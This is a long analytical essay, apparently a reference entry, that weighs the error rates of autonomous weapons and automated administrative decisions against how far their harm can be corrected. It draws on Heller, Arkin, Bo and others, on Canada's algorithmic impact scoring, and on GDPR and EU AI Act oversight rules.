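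Arkin writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that robots can ultimately obey the laws of war better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow, well-defined situations. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He considers an outright ban premature but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. If robots do outperform soldiers, he thinks there may be a moral imperative to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch, which wants autonomous weapons banned, had itself spoken of a moral imperative to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

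### The claim of those who would be spared

The best reason for letting the number of deaths decide is that each person at risk has reason to want the safer method. Suppose a thousand civilians live where an army is fighting and don't know which of them it will mistake for fighters. If machines would halve the risk to each of them, they all have reason to want machines. If the army sent soldiers instead, the families of those killed by mistake could complain that it knew of a safer method and declined to use it. Replying that a human being had made the error would be a poor answer. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, considers the suggestion that machine errors differ in kind from human ones and asks, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?"

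This reasoning assumes that the machine lowers the risk for everyone. Suppose it halves the total number of deaths but makes most of its mistakes about people who often change their phone numbers. The legal scholar Marta Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that targeting software can treat this habit, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. A refugee who borrows one phone after another might then be in more danger from the machine than from soldiers, and could reasonably object even though fewer people died overall. Anyone who defends the machine on behalf of the people it spares therefore has to show both that it lowers total deaths and who bears its remaining errors.

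The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, attacks the demand for human control more directly. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful moral control", which requires only that the right thing happen, whoever or whatever brings it about. He says we would choose a good robot that would kill only someone deserving over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving. Most people probably would, and the example shows that human control isn't essential in every imaginable case. But MacIntosh stipulates that the robot is right, which is what people dispute about real weapons.

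Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, goes further and imagines a war in which nobody gets hurt. In his "ideal warfare scenario", nations agree to settle their wars by having robots fight each other in a zone without civilians, and the loser accepts the result. Some theories hold that autonomous weapons are wrong because machines can't act for reasons, show respect or bear responsibility, which implies that even this war would be wrong. Madock considers this absurd and concludes that these theories misidentify what is wrong with the weapons, though he does not recommend deploying them. He may be right about the theories, but his scenario doesn't help us weigh a machine's mistakes against a soldier's, because neither could kill the wrong person in a war without human targets.

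In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, doesn't require machines to make fewer mistakes than people. If they obey the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in control, such as a piloted drone, he thinks a state fighting a just war should use them, because they spare its soldiers death, trauma and guilt. When a machine kills a civilian by mistake, its designers, testers and regulators may share blame that would otherwise fall on one young soldier. Riesen argues that spreading blame makes it less bad, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred.

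That argument shows little benefit to civilians, who face the same risk as before. They may even be worse off, because victims' relatives will find it harder to hold anyone to account when each of fifty people bears a fiftieth of the blame. Riesen presents the argument as a reason against banning research, which other objections could outweigh, and equal risk may be enough for that limited purpose.

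### Heller's test

Heller's version avoids several of these weaknesses because he ties permission to particular circumstances. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he complains that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. In a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he argues instead that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this.

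Heller thinks autonomous weapons may soon comply with the laws of war better than people do in the air and at sea. In close fighting in dense cities, he says, that may take decades or never happen. A good record against warships would therefore not justify an army's use of similar software in a refugee camp. If machines turn out never to comply better than people, Heller promises to join the campaign to ban them.

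Heller is optimistic partly because the laws of war rely heavily on visible signs to classify people and things. A combatant in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and someone who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller infers that many of the judgements these laws require amount to recognising objects, which machines may come to do better than people. Machines can also be trained on far more situations than soldiers can, and no exercise can make a soldier feel the fear of actually being killed.

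Heller admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns, where a soldier has to understand what is going on. Such exceptions may be common in the wars that most worry his critics. A man asleep at home isn't wearing a uniform or waving a flag, and a camera can't show whether he belongs to an armed group. Heller's argument is therefore strongest for fighting between regular forces and weakest for the kind of targeting that led to the reported errors in Gaza.

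### A measure of unrepaired harm

"Fewer mistakes" may mean fewer wrong decisions, or it may mean fewer wrong decisions that leave lasting harm. The following formula, which is this reference's own, illustrates the difference. None of the writers discussed here uses it, and the numbers are invented.

unrepaired harm per decision = *e* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d* × *r*) × *h*

- *e* is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong;
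- *s* is the share of those errors that someone stops in time;
- *d* is the share of the remaining errors that someone later detects;
- *r* is the share of the harm that a remedy restores after detection;
- *h* is the harm that one uncorrected error does.

Suppose an agency uses software to stop benefit payments. In a thousand decisions, the software makes 40 errors (*e* = 4%). Staff catch four of them in time (*s* = 10%), so 36 people wrongly lose their payments. If the agency later detects 80 percent of these errors and a remedy restores 90 percent of the harm in each, it repairs 72 percent of the total harm, and what remains is equivalent to about ten errors with no remedy. If the agency detects only 20 percent, the remaining harm is equivalent to about thirty such errors, even though the compensation is just as generous.

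For a death, *r* is near zero, so the third factor is close to 1 however many errors investigators find. The number of wrongful deaths then depends on *e* and *s* alone:

| Process | Error rate (*e*) | Errors stopped in time (*s*) | Wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human process | 6% | 50% | 30 |
| Machine | 4% | 10% | 36 |
| Machine under better supervision | 4% | 25% | 30 |
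| More accurate machine | 2% | 10% | 18 |

The machine makes a third fewer errors than the human process but causes a fifth more wrongful deaths (in 3.6 percent of decisions, compared with 3.0 percent), because people rarely catch its errors in time. It would match the human process if its designers cut its error rate to 3.3 percent or its supervisors stopped a quarter of its errors. If its error rate fell to 2 percent, it would be clearly better even with poor supervision.

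Arkin and Heller can accept all of this, since they care about the resulting deaths rather than error rates themselves. But they cannot infer from a machine's greater accuracy alone that it will cause fewer wrongful deaths. The finality of death does not favour the human process either, since *r* is near zero for both. The humans have an advantage in this example because they stop half their errors, though real reviewers may stop far fewer.

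The formula measures harm per decision and leaves out how many decisions there will be. If the more accurate machine lets an army attack five times as often, it will wrongly kill 90 people where the human process killed 30. The extra attacks might also save people by stopping more fighters, but somebody would have to show that they do. A similar problem arises with the number of wars. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would lower casualties and so make democracies readier to fight. He answers that most weapons of the past century had the same effect, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general. Riesen adds that the extent to which safer wars become more frequent is an empirical question. Both points are fair, but anyone who judges weapons by the harm they leave behind has to count the harm from additional wars.

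### The value of waiting

Whether someone stops an error often depends on whether the decision can wait. Economists call what a person loses by acting too early *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on whether to develop a natural area. Flooding a valley for a dam is permanent, but planners who wait can still build the dam later. If they will learn more about the valley's worth in the coming years, building now also gives up the chance to act on that information. The same year, the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

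The same calculation applies to strikes. Suppose an army has traced 100 men and believes each is a fighter about to carry out an attack that will kill two people. It is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Each strike would kill only its target, and one more day of surveillance would show whether he is a fighter.

If the army strikes at once, 20 innocent men die. If it waits a day, surveillance clears those 20 and the army strikes only the other 80. If none of the fighters acts in the meantime, no innocent person dies, so the option to wait is worth 20 lives.

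But waiting can also have irreversible consequences, as it can for a sentry who holds his fire. If 5 percent of the fighters carry out their attacks during that day, 8 people die. If 25 percent do, 40 people die, twice as many as if the army had struck immediately. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths when 12.5 percent of the fighters attack. Always delaying would therefore sometimes cause more innocent deaths than it prevented. A man driving a truck bomb towards a market is almost certain to attack within the day, whereas the chance that a low-ranking suspect asleep at home will do so is probably far below 12.5 percent.

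Which policy is better also depends on how much the surveillance reveals. If it clears only 10 of the 20 innocent men, striking at once is better when more than 6.25 percent of the fighters would attack that day.

Autonomous weapons could make waiting easier. A patrol under threat may not be able to wait another minute, but an army can let a robot take the risk, because no one dies if it is destroyed. Riesen concludes that armies could demand more certainty about a target's identity before attacking, and use non-lethal means more often. This is one of the better arguments for robots on the battlefield, but as Riesen recognises, remotely controlled vehicles offer the same advantage. That advantage comes from moving the soldier out of danger, which an army can do while leaving the decision to a person.

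MacIntosh disputes that the chance to reconsider is always worth having. A commander may judge more clearly when planning an attack than in the confusion of carrying it out. An enemy might hack a weapon that its owner can recall by radio. Some weapons don't permit second thoughts, since nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits. MacIntosh also says the mere possibility of a mistake is no reason to reconsider, because every decision carries that possibility, and heeding it would prevent anyone from ever acting. Option value similarly requires a real prospect of learning something useful.

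MacIntosh's cases assume a conscientious commander who acts on the best information available at launch. That is reasonable for a missile that will hit a known ship in two minutes, but much less so for a weapon that will search a district for hours, because most of what matters about its eventual target is unknown when someone activates it. MacIntosh agrees that new information after launch, for instance that many more people will die than expected, can oblige a commander to call off an attack, but the commander can do so only if the weapon can still receive the order.

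### Choosing mistakes that are cheap to correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge applied a related idea to whole technologies. The dilemma he described is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Because he distrusted forecasts, he advised decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

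An army can follow this advice when deciding whether to adopt a weapon, although a death cannot be undone. It can try the weapon where mistakes will be obvious, keep the people and equipment it would need if it gave the weapon up, and withdraw it if it performs badly. Arkin's call for a restricted and gradual introduction fits this approach, as does MacIntosh's view that the fault with landmines is that armies lay them without any plan for deactivating them when the war ends. MacIntosh's suggestion that an army under pressure might let a robot learn from live combat fits less well, because some of the mistakes it learned from would be wrongful killings.

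Choosing the more correctable process can mean more wrongful deaths, at least for some years. Suppose one army uses a process that wrongly kills people in 5 percent of decisions, but it investigates its mistakes each year and cuts the rate by a tenth. A rival's process starts at 4 percent and stays there because nobody examines its errors. After three annual reviews, the first army's rate is down to about 3.6 percent. But if both make the same number of decisions every year, the first army will have wrongly killed more people in total until the sixth year. Those who judge by harm will ask what entitles an army to kill those additional people in the early years. Followers of Collingridge can answer that nobody knows beforehand how accurate a process will be, and that an army that never looks for its errors can't know that its rate is 4 percent.

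The automated process may improve faster than the human one. Heller thinks armies are far more likely to find ways to improve their weapons than to find ways to improve their soldiers, whose biases have persisted despite training. MacIntosh adds that once one robot has learned to decide well, engineers can copy what it has learned into others. They can copy an undetected fault just as easily. In either case, the benefit depends on how many errors people detect.

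### Whether humans and machines can be compared

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic doubt that Heller has good evidence for his forecast. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they trace two of his figures to their sources. The 94.78 percent accuracy rate for object recognition comes from a company's own material, and the nearly 95 percent certainty in detecting weapons comes from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels.

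An army could not tell from such figures how often it would attack the wrong person, even if they remained accurate on a battlefield. Suppose a scanner correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people, and that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are armed. The scanner flags 95 armed people and 495 unarmed people, so about 84 percent of the people it flags are unarmed. Some of the 95 armed people may be police officers or shopkeepers.

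Schwarz and Renic also argue that weapons should be judged by how armies actually use them. They cite a report that users of Project Maven, an American system that proposes targets, could approve as many as 80 an hour. A system that would be accurate if people used it slowly and carefully may do much worse at that pace. They call it "an article of faith" that autonomous weapons will morally outperform soldiers.

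Schwarz and Renic also make a deeper objection, that comparing people and machines side by side is unproductive. They argue that the laws of war presuppose human agents who understand what killing means, and a machine understands nothing. Heller replies that either they predict machines will always do worse, in which case evidence could change their minds, or they would reject machines even if machines killed fewer civilians, in which case they owe those civilians an explanation. The challenge is fair, and their article doesn't clearly meet it. Christof Heyns took the second position. In a passage that Heller quotes, he wrote that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of the decision to use force "even if it may be more accurate than humans".

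Heller and his critics disagree less about what armies should do now than their tone suggests. Heller agrees that states should distrust companies' claims, and a figure from a shopping mall could not meet the burden of proof he sets. He also says that his position, unlike theirs, is falsifiable. That is true of his test, because a particular weapon can fail it in a particular situation. But his prediction that machines will one day do better has no deadline, so its defenders can always answer a failed trial by saying that the day hasn't come yet.

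Bo's objection is harder for Heller to accommodate because it concerns what an error rate measures. She argues that most armed forces plan to combine people and machines, so the useful question is how well the combination works. People choose and label the data, software proposes a target based on their assumptions, and an officer approves it under time pressure. When the wrong person dies, the mistake may not come from any one of them. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the computer had the right altitude but displayed it as a number, leaving a frightened crew to work out whether the plane was climbing. Calling that a human error, and counting it in favour of machines, would ignore how the display contributed to the mistake.

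In the formula, *e* and *s* influence each other. Suppose officers working without software choose wrongly in 6 percent of cases and colleagues stop half of those errors, which leaves wrongful deaths in 3.0 percent of decisions. The army then introduces software that lowers the error rate to 4 percent. Because the software is usually right, the colleagues relax and stop only a fifth of the remaining errors. Wrongful deaths rise to 3.2 percent, although anyone comparing only the error rates would have expected a clear improvement.

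Bo also questions whether anyone has the figures needed for a comparison. Militaries are secretive, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states don't agree on how many errors would make a weapon unlawful. An accuracy rate describes performance on the data used for testing, and a war soon produces situations unlike those in that data. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that extensive records show how accurately soldiers shoot. But a soldier can shoot accurately at the wrong person, so shooting records don't show how often soldiers misidentify their targets.

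*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* suggests a better comparison, between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use ordinary ones. No weapon has a single reliability score, since a rifle that works well in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working there longer than a novice would. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its path and can't tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a commander fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, the mistake is the commander's, because the missile worked as designed.

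Heller accepts that human and machine teams need study, but he sees no reason to assume that software makes the people worse. Automation bias does damage only when the software is wrong, and when it is right, the greater danger is an officer who distrusts it. So he wants humans in the loop only if autonomous weapons can't be trusted. But trustworthiness is a matter of degree. A machine that is right 98 times in a hundred generally deserves trust, yet a human check would be valuable in the two cases where it is wrong, and nobody knows in advance which two they are. The value of the check depends on how many of those errors the reviewer catches and how many sound decisions he overturns.

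Systems can still be judged by the harm they leave behind. An army could compare how many people were wrongly killed in similar operations with and without the software. It would need equally thorough records of both kinds of operation, including the mistakes that soldiers make without any software. A state that has never counted those mistakes can't meet the burden of proof that Heller places on it.

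## Civilian rules that grade uses by how far they can be undone

A wrongful death cannot be undone, but most automated decisions are less final. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit may repay it within a week, or two years later when the tenant has already lost her flat, or it may never discover the mistake. Some regulators conclude that correctability is a matter of degree, and that an agency should take more care before making decisions that would be harder to correct.

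The formula for unrepaired harm supports grading uses by how far they can be undone. In the example of wrongly stopped benefits, the more diligent agency repaired 72 percent of the harm from the errors its staff missed. If those errors had been beyond repair, a reviewer would have had to stop 72 percent of them in advance to leave people equally well off. In general, to make up for the lost chance of correction, a reviewer has to stop a share of errors equal to *d* × *r*, where *d* is the share of errors detected later and *r* is the share of harm that a remedy repairs. Grading also saves effort. If an agency's officers had to approve every fishing permit, they would have less time for deportations.

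### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government applies this idea to decisions about permits, benefits, immigration and similar matters. Its rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The score places the system in one of four levels, and many of the department's duties depend on the level. The 2023 text of the directive set them out like this:

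| Level | Typical impact of a decision | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | At least one | System may decide alone | None |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | At least one | A human | Deputy head of the department |
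| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties also increased with the level. At Level I, a department did not have to tell people that software would help decide their case, and it could explain its decisions in general terms on a website. At higher levels, it had to give notice and tell anyone it refused a benefit the reasons for that particular refusal. Level I required no staff training, while Level IV required recurring courses. Some duties applied at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

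The largest step is from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision. No level forbids automation. Even for decisions with irreversible and perpetual effects, the directive requires better procedure, much as the justices in *Woodson* did for death sentences. Under the directive's definition of procedural fairness, the law requires more of it for more significant decisions, so the levels extend an older principle of Canadian administrative law to software.

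The directive still applies when an officer signs off on the software's output. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only give the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. One of the guide's examples is facial recognition that picks people out for extra scrutiny. A Canadian federal department that adopted the London arrangement, where software raises an alert and officers decide what to do, would therefore need an assessment.

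### How a system gets its score

The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and those about impact up to 52. The impact questions cover how far a decision can be reversed and how long its effects last, as well as its effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment. The other 62 points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

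Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as keeping an audit trail or consulting the people affected. If it earns at least 80 percent of these points (62 or more), it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

A hypothetical system that decides whether foreign workers may stay in the country scores 48 points for impact, 6 for the type of decision, 22 for data and 14 for everything else. The total of 90 is 53 percent of 169, which puts the system in Level III. But the department has earned 62 mitigation points, so it deducts 15 percent from the score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and moves the system to Level II. Under the duties in the 2023 text, the system could then refuse a worker without a human making the final decision, although an expulsion is no easier to undo than before.

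Some mitigation deserves this reward, such as a good appeal process, which earns points on the questionnaire and makes errors easier to correct. But the discount applies to the whole score, whatever the department did to earn it. Careful privacy protection is valuable, for example, but it won't help a wrongly expelled worker get his job back.

A more basic problem is that a system can cause irreversible harm and still avoid the upper levels because it uses simple data and a simple algorithm. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about impact would receive all 52 impact points, which is 31 percent of the total and would put it in Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. No real system would score nothing elsewhere, but to reach Level IV this one would need another 77 points, about two thirds of those available in the other sections.

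### Whether the new wording weakens the test

An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments that reversibility and expected duration distinguished the levels. The 2026 edition drops that statement and mentions reversibility and duration alongside the system's operating context and the risks of its data.

The scoring has changed much less than the description, so this is a smaller retreat than it looks. The earlier questionnaire had 51 risk questions worth 126 points, 42 of them for impact. A system with the worst possible impact and no other risk points would have scored 33 percent, which would also have put it in Level II. Reversibility never determined the level by itself, even when the page implied that it did. Impact's share of the points has since fallen to 31 percent.

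If a department put an irreversible decision in Level II, the old wording let critics object that the decision didn't fit the level's definition. Now the department can reply that reversibility is one factor among many. The Secretariat could fix this by requiring that any system whose errors would cause irreversible harm be placed in at least Level III, whatever its total score.

The directive has also changed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the scale from easily reversible to irreversible but added context and data to the description of each level. The 2026 assessment page refers to a reporting duty that appears in the draft but not in the 2023 text, so at least some of the proposals seem to have been adopted. However, the page lists the duty to consult lawyers under a different section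 number from either version, so the text in force is not identical to the draft. According to the page, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still increase with the level.

Several of the draft's proposals would make correction easier. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and use those records to fix problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Staff could override decisions even at the lower levels. If departments do all this, people may be better protected than they were under the old definition of the levels, because a record of past errors is better evidence of how reversible a decision is than a prediction.

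### A reversible decision in the employment insurance programme

The result of an impact assessment depends heavily on the person who fills in the form, as a Canadian case shows. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a program that sorts old employment insurance claims. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and the number rose to over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The program predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the files with no predicted change.

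The department used an older version of the questionnaire and gave the program 30 points, which put it in Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, including four for exchanging information with other computer systems. The department described the effects of a decision as reversible and brief, and each of those answers added one point.

According to the department, the worst outcome is that a claimant entitled to a higher benefit has her file marked "no change". An officer can reverse this by reopening the file and paying her the difference, but only if someone finds the mistake. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, and staff check a random sample of closed files. At Level I, however, the department doesn't have to tell her that software sorted her claim, and it reported that the program couldn't produce reasons for its output. If she doesn't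 know that the new information should have raised her benefit, she has no reason to ask. The remedy may restore nearly all of her loss (*r* close to 1), but she is unlikely to receive it if the department rarely detects such errors (*d* close to 0).

The program also works on claims that have ended or gone dormant. A claimant who was underpaid may have borrowed money or fallen behind on rent while she was out of work. Paying her the difference years later may not make up for the harm of going without it.

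The assessment gives the program's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims as 90 percent, which could mean two things. If nine in ten of the files it marks "no change" need none, 100,000 closed files would include 10,000 with the wrong benefit, some too high and some too low. If instead the program recognises nine in ten of the claims that need no change, the figure can't be used to work out how many underpaid people the program misses.

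The department was supposed to explain on the form why it considers the effects reversible and brief. It wrote a paragraph about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks, which has nothing to do with reversibility. It used the same paragraph to explain the effects on rights and dignity. The answers may still be correct, but the paragraph doesn't show whether they are.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* places a very similar claims program in Level II with only 27 points, presumably because the department used a different version of the questionnaire. Under the 2023 text, moving up to Level II adds a duty to give notice and consult an outside expert. Two programs that do almost the same job can therefore be subject to different duties because of how the Secretariat weighted the questions at the time.

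### Who checks the score

Departments complete these assessments themselves, and they have reasons to prefer a low score, which means less work, fewer approvals and a quicker launch. The instructions also require a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied whether people recover from its mistakes can therefore score lower than one that studied this and found that they don't. A cautious rule would treat an unknown effect as irreversible until the department showed otherwise.

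Expert review might catch such errors, but guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) lets departments select their own reviewers, including people from elsewhere in government. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, carried out Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. Their task included validating the impact assessment, and they may have done it well, but they were reviewing the work of colleagues in the same government. Level I programs get no review, so a department that wrongly scores a program at Level I also avoids the review that might have exposed the mistake.

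The Secretariat decides how many points to give each question by judging its importance relative to the other questions (World Privacy Forum, 2024). This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show that systems with higher scores do more harm. The World Privacy Forum warns that governments can misuse such measurements and end up with tools that don't accomplish what people wanted from them. The Secretariat could test the scale by comparing the scores with the complaints and reversals that departments later record.

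Enforcement is another weak point. Mabkhout's article on the place of directives in Canadian law observes that they are not truly legally binding. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences on a department that fails to comply, but this does not give a refused applicant something to rely on in court.

Publishing the assessments partly makes up for these faults. Anyone can read the employment insurance assessment and see that the explanation doesn't answer the question, which the public would have missed if the assessment were secret.

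### Harm that nobody can restore

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain a similar idea for companies. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them. They ask companies to look for ways in which their business might harm people's rights, to prevent or reduce that harm, and to help provide a remedy for harm they have caused. A company that can't deal with everything at once should begin with the most severe effects, which it identifies by asking three questions:

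- how grave the harm is (its scale);
- how many people it affects (its scope);
- whether anyone can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before (its irremediable character).

Under the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. This avoids the flaw in the Canadian scoring, where good answers elsewhere can outweigh irreversibility. If a company's software wrongly exposes a political dissident to a violent government, the company can't lower the severity by pointing out that only one person suffered or that the software used little data.

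The principles also cover the person's situation, which can remain bad after the decision is reversed. Jalil Richardson's losses, for example, outlasted the charges against him. Someone filling in a form that covered only whether the authorities could withdraw a charge would have recorded his arrest as reversible.

His case also fits another part of the principles, under which companies should give priority to harm that a delayed response would make impossible to remedy. Many civilian errors are of this kind. If a bank unfreezes an account after a day, it may have done little damage, but if it takes three months, the owner's business may have closed. Reversibility therefore depends partly on how fast the institution works, and an agency could make its decisions easier to undo by answering complaints sooner.

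But the principles are not binding law, and companies usually judge the severity of their own effects. The principles also rank harms by priority but set no limit on how much irremediable harm is acceptable. Since they apply to every industry, a company that supplies targeting software to an army should put wrongful deaths at the top of its list. The ranking alone doesn't settle whether the company should then refuse the contract.

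### The right to have a person look again

Data protection law gives people a more direct way to correct a decision. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The law allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, she has explicitly consented, or other legislation authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, she can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Legislation that authorises such decisions must also protect her rights.

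The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an institution can put an employee between the software and the person affected. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the right can still apply when a human nominally makes the final decision.

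The right to a human reviewer applies only to decisions with significant effects, and it applies equally to all of them, however hard they are to undo. Someone refused a loan has the same right as someone refused a place to live. This rule is simple to state, but it gives an institution no particular reason to assign its best reviewers to the decisions that do lasting damage.

Britain kept the EU's rule on automated decisions when it left the Union, but the UK Government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since changed it. Wilson Sonsini's *UK Introduces New Legislation Amending Privacy Laws* (2025) describes the change as a relaxation. Before the Act, a British company could let software alone make a significant decision about someone only if an exception applied. It now has much more freedom to do so, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records or ethnic origin.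 It must still inform the person, hear her objections and provide human intervention if she asks for it.

So people keep the right to a human review, but the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it. That may be sensible for a refused phone contract, but it is worse for an eviction, because the tenant may have nowhere to return to by the time a human looks at the case. The Act bases its stricter rules on how sensitive the data is, which is a poor guide to whether the result can be undone. For example, software could evict a family using data no more sensitive than a payment history.

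### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. The main safeguard against individual errors is human oversight, apart from some special rules for live face recognition. Developers must design a high-risk system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Under the Act, supervisors should also be made aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

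These conditions make it possible to catch an error but don't guarantee that anyone will. A supervisor with full authority to reverse the output may have only three minutes for each case. The Canadian directive has the same limitation. In the formula, a reviewer makes up for an irreversible decision only if he stops enough errors, and neither set of rules specifies how many is enough.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If an organisation relies on the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if an employee made the final choice, so it covers cases that Article 22 may miss. However, the person must rely on another law to have the decision overturned.

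In 2025 the Court of Justice considered a phone company's refusal to give a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an intelligible account of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency might tell her how different data would have changed the result. Such information may help her pass the next credit check without showing that the last one was wrong, as Huang and Grote's distinction between recourse and contestability implies.

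Much of this has been postponed. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for AI built into products. In June 2026 the Parliament and then the Council approved what Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) calls the first substantive changes to the Act since its adoption. These moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

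That is a fair reason to postpone a duty that companies don't yet know how to meet. But employers and banks can keep using the systems in the meantime, so the people they make decisions about bear the burden of the delay.

These rules also allow self-assessment. A developer whose system is used in a listed high-risk area can avoid the duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. It must document that conclusion before selling the system, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduces the information required for registration. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but they have to suspect a mistake first, and a shorter entry gives them less information that might reveal one.

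### Why the scale stops before the battlefield

Both the Canadian and the EU rules leave out the military. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. If a police force adopts a system built for an army, the Act applies to that use.

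Canada's directive applies to departments as the Financial Administration Act defines them, and that definition doesn't include the Canadian Armed Forces. It does include the Department of National Defence, so the directive covers the department's decisions about a civilian employee's job but not a soldier's decision to fire a weapon. The directive also exempts national security systems, though the Secretariat's guide to the directive's scope urges departments that use these systems for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

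Neither exclusion implies that grading by reversibility stops making sense when lives are at stake. A wrongful killing fits the description of Level IV, irreversible and perpetual, better than any decision about benefits. Military uses that risk such killings would need the strictest safeguards by the regulators' own reasoning, but the regulators don't address them because the power to regulate armies lies elsewhere.

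Some civilian safeguards would fail if an army copied them. It can't notify a suspected fighter that software is scoring him, or send him reasons and the address of an appeals office. It can require a human to make the final decision, but that may achieve little, since the reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets would already satisfy the 2023 wording. Other duties could carry over almost unchanged. An army could log every recommendation, record how often officers reject one, have outside experts test the system, and get a minister's approval before first use, all without warning anyone on its target list.

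## How states and developers draw the line for weapons

States discuss rules for autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. One of its protocols draws a line at irreversible harm. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision". The ban protects even enemy soldiers, whom an army may lawfully kill, because states object to the cruelty of the injury whether or not the laser hits the right person.

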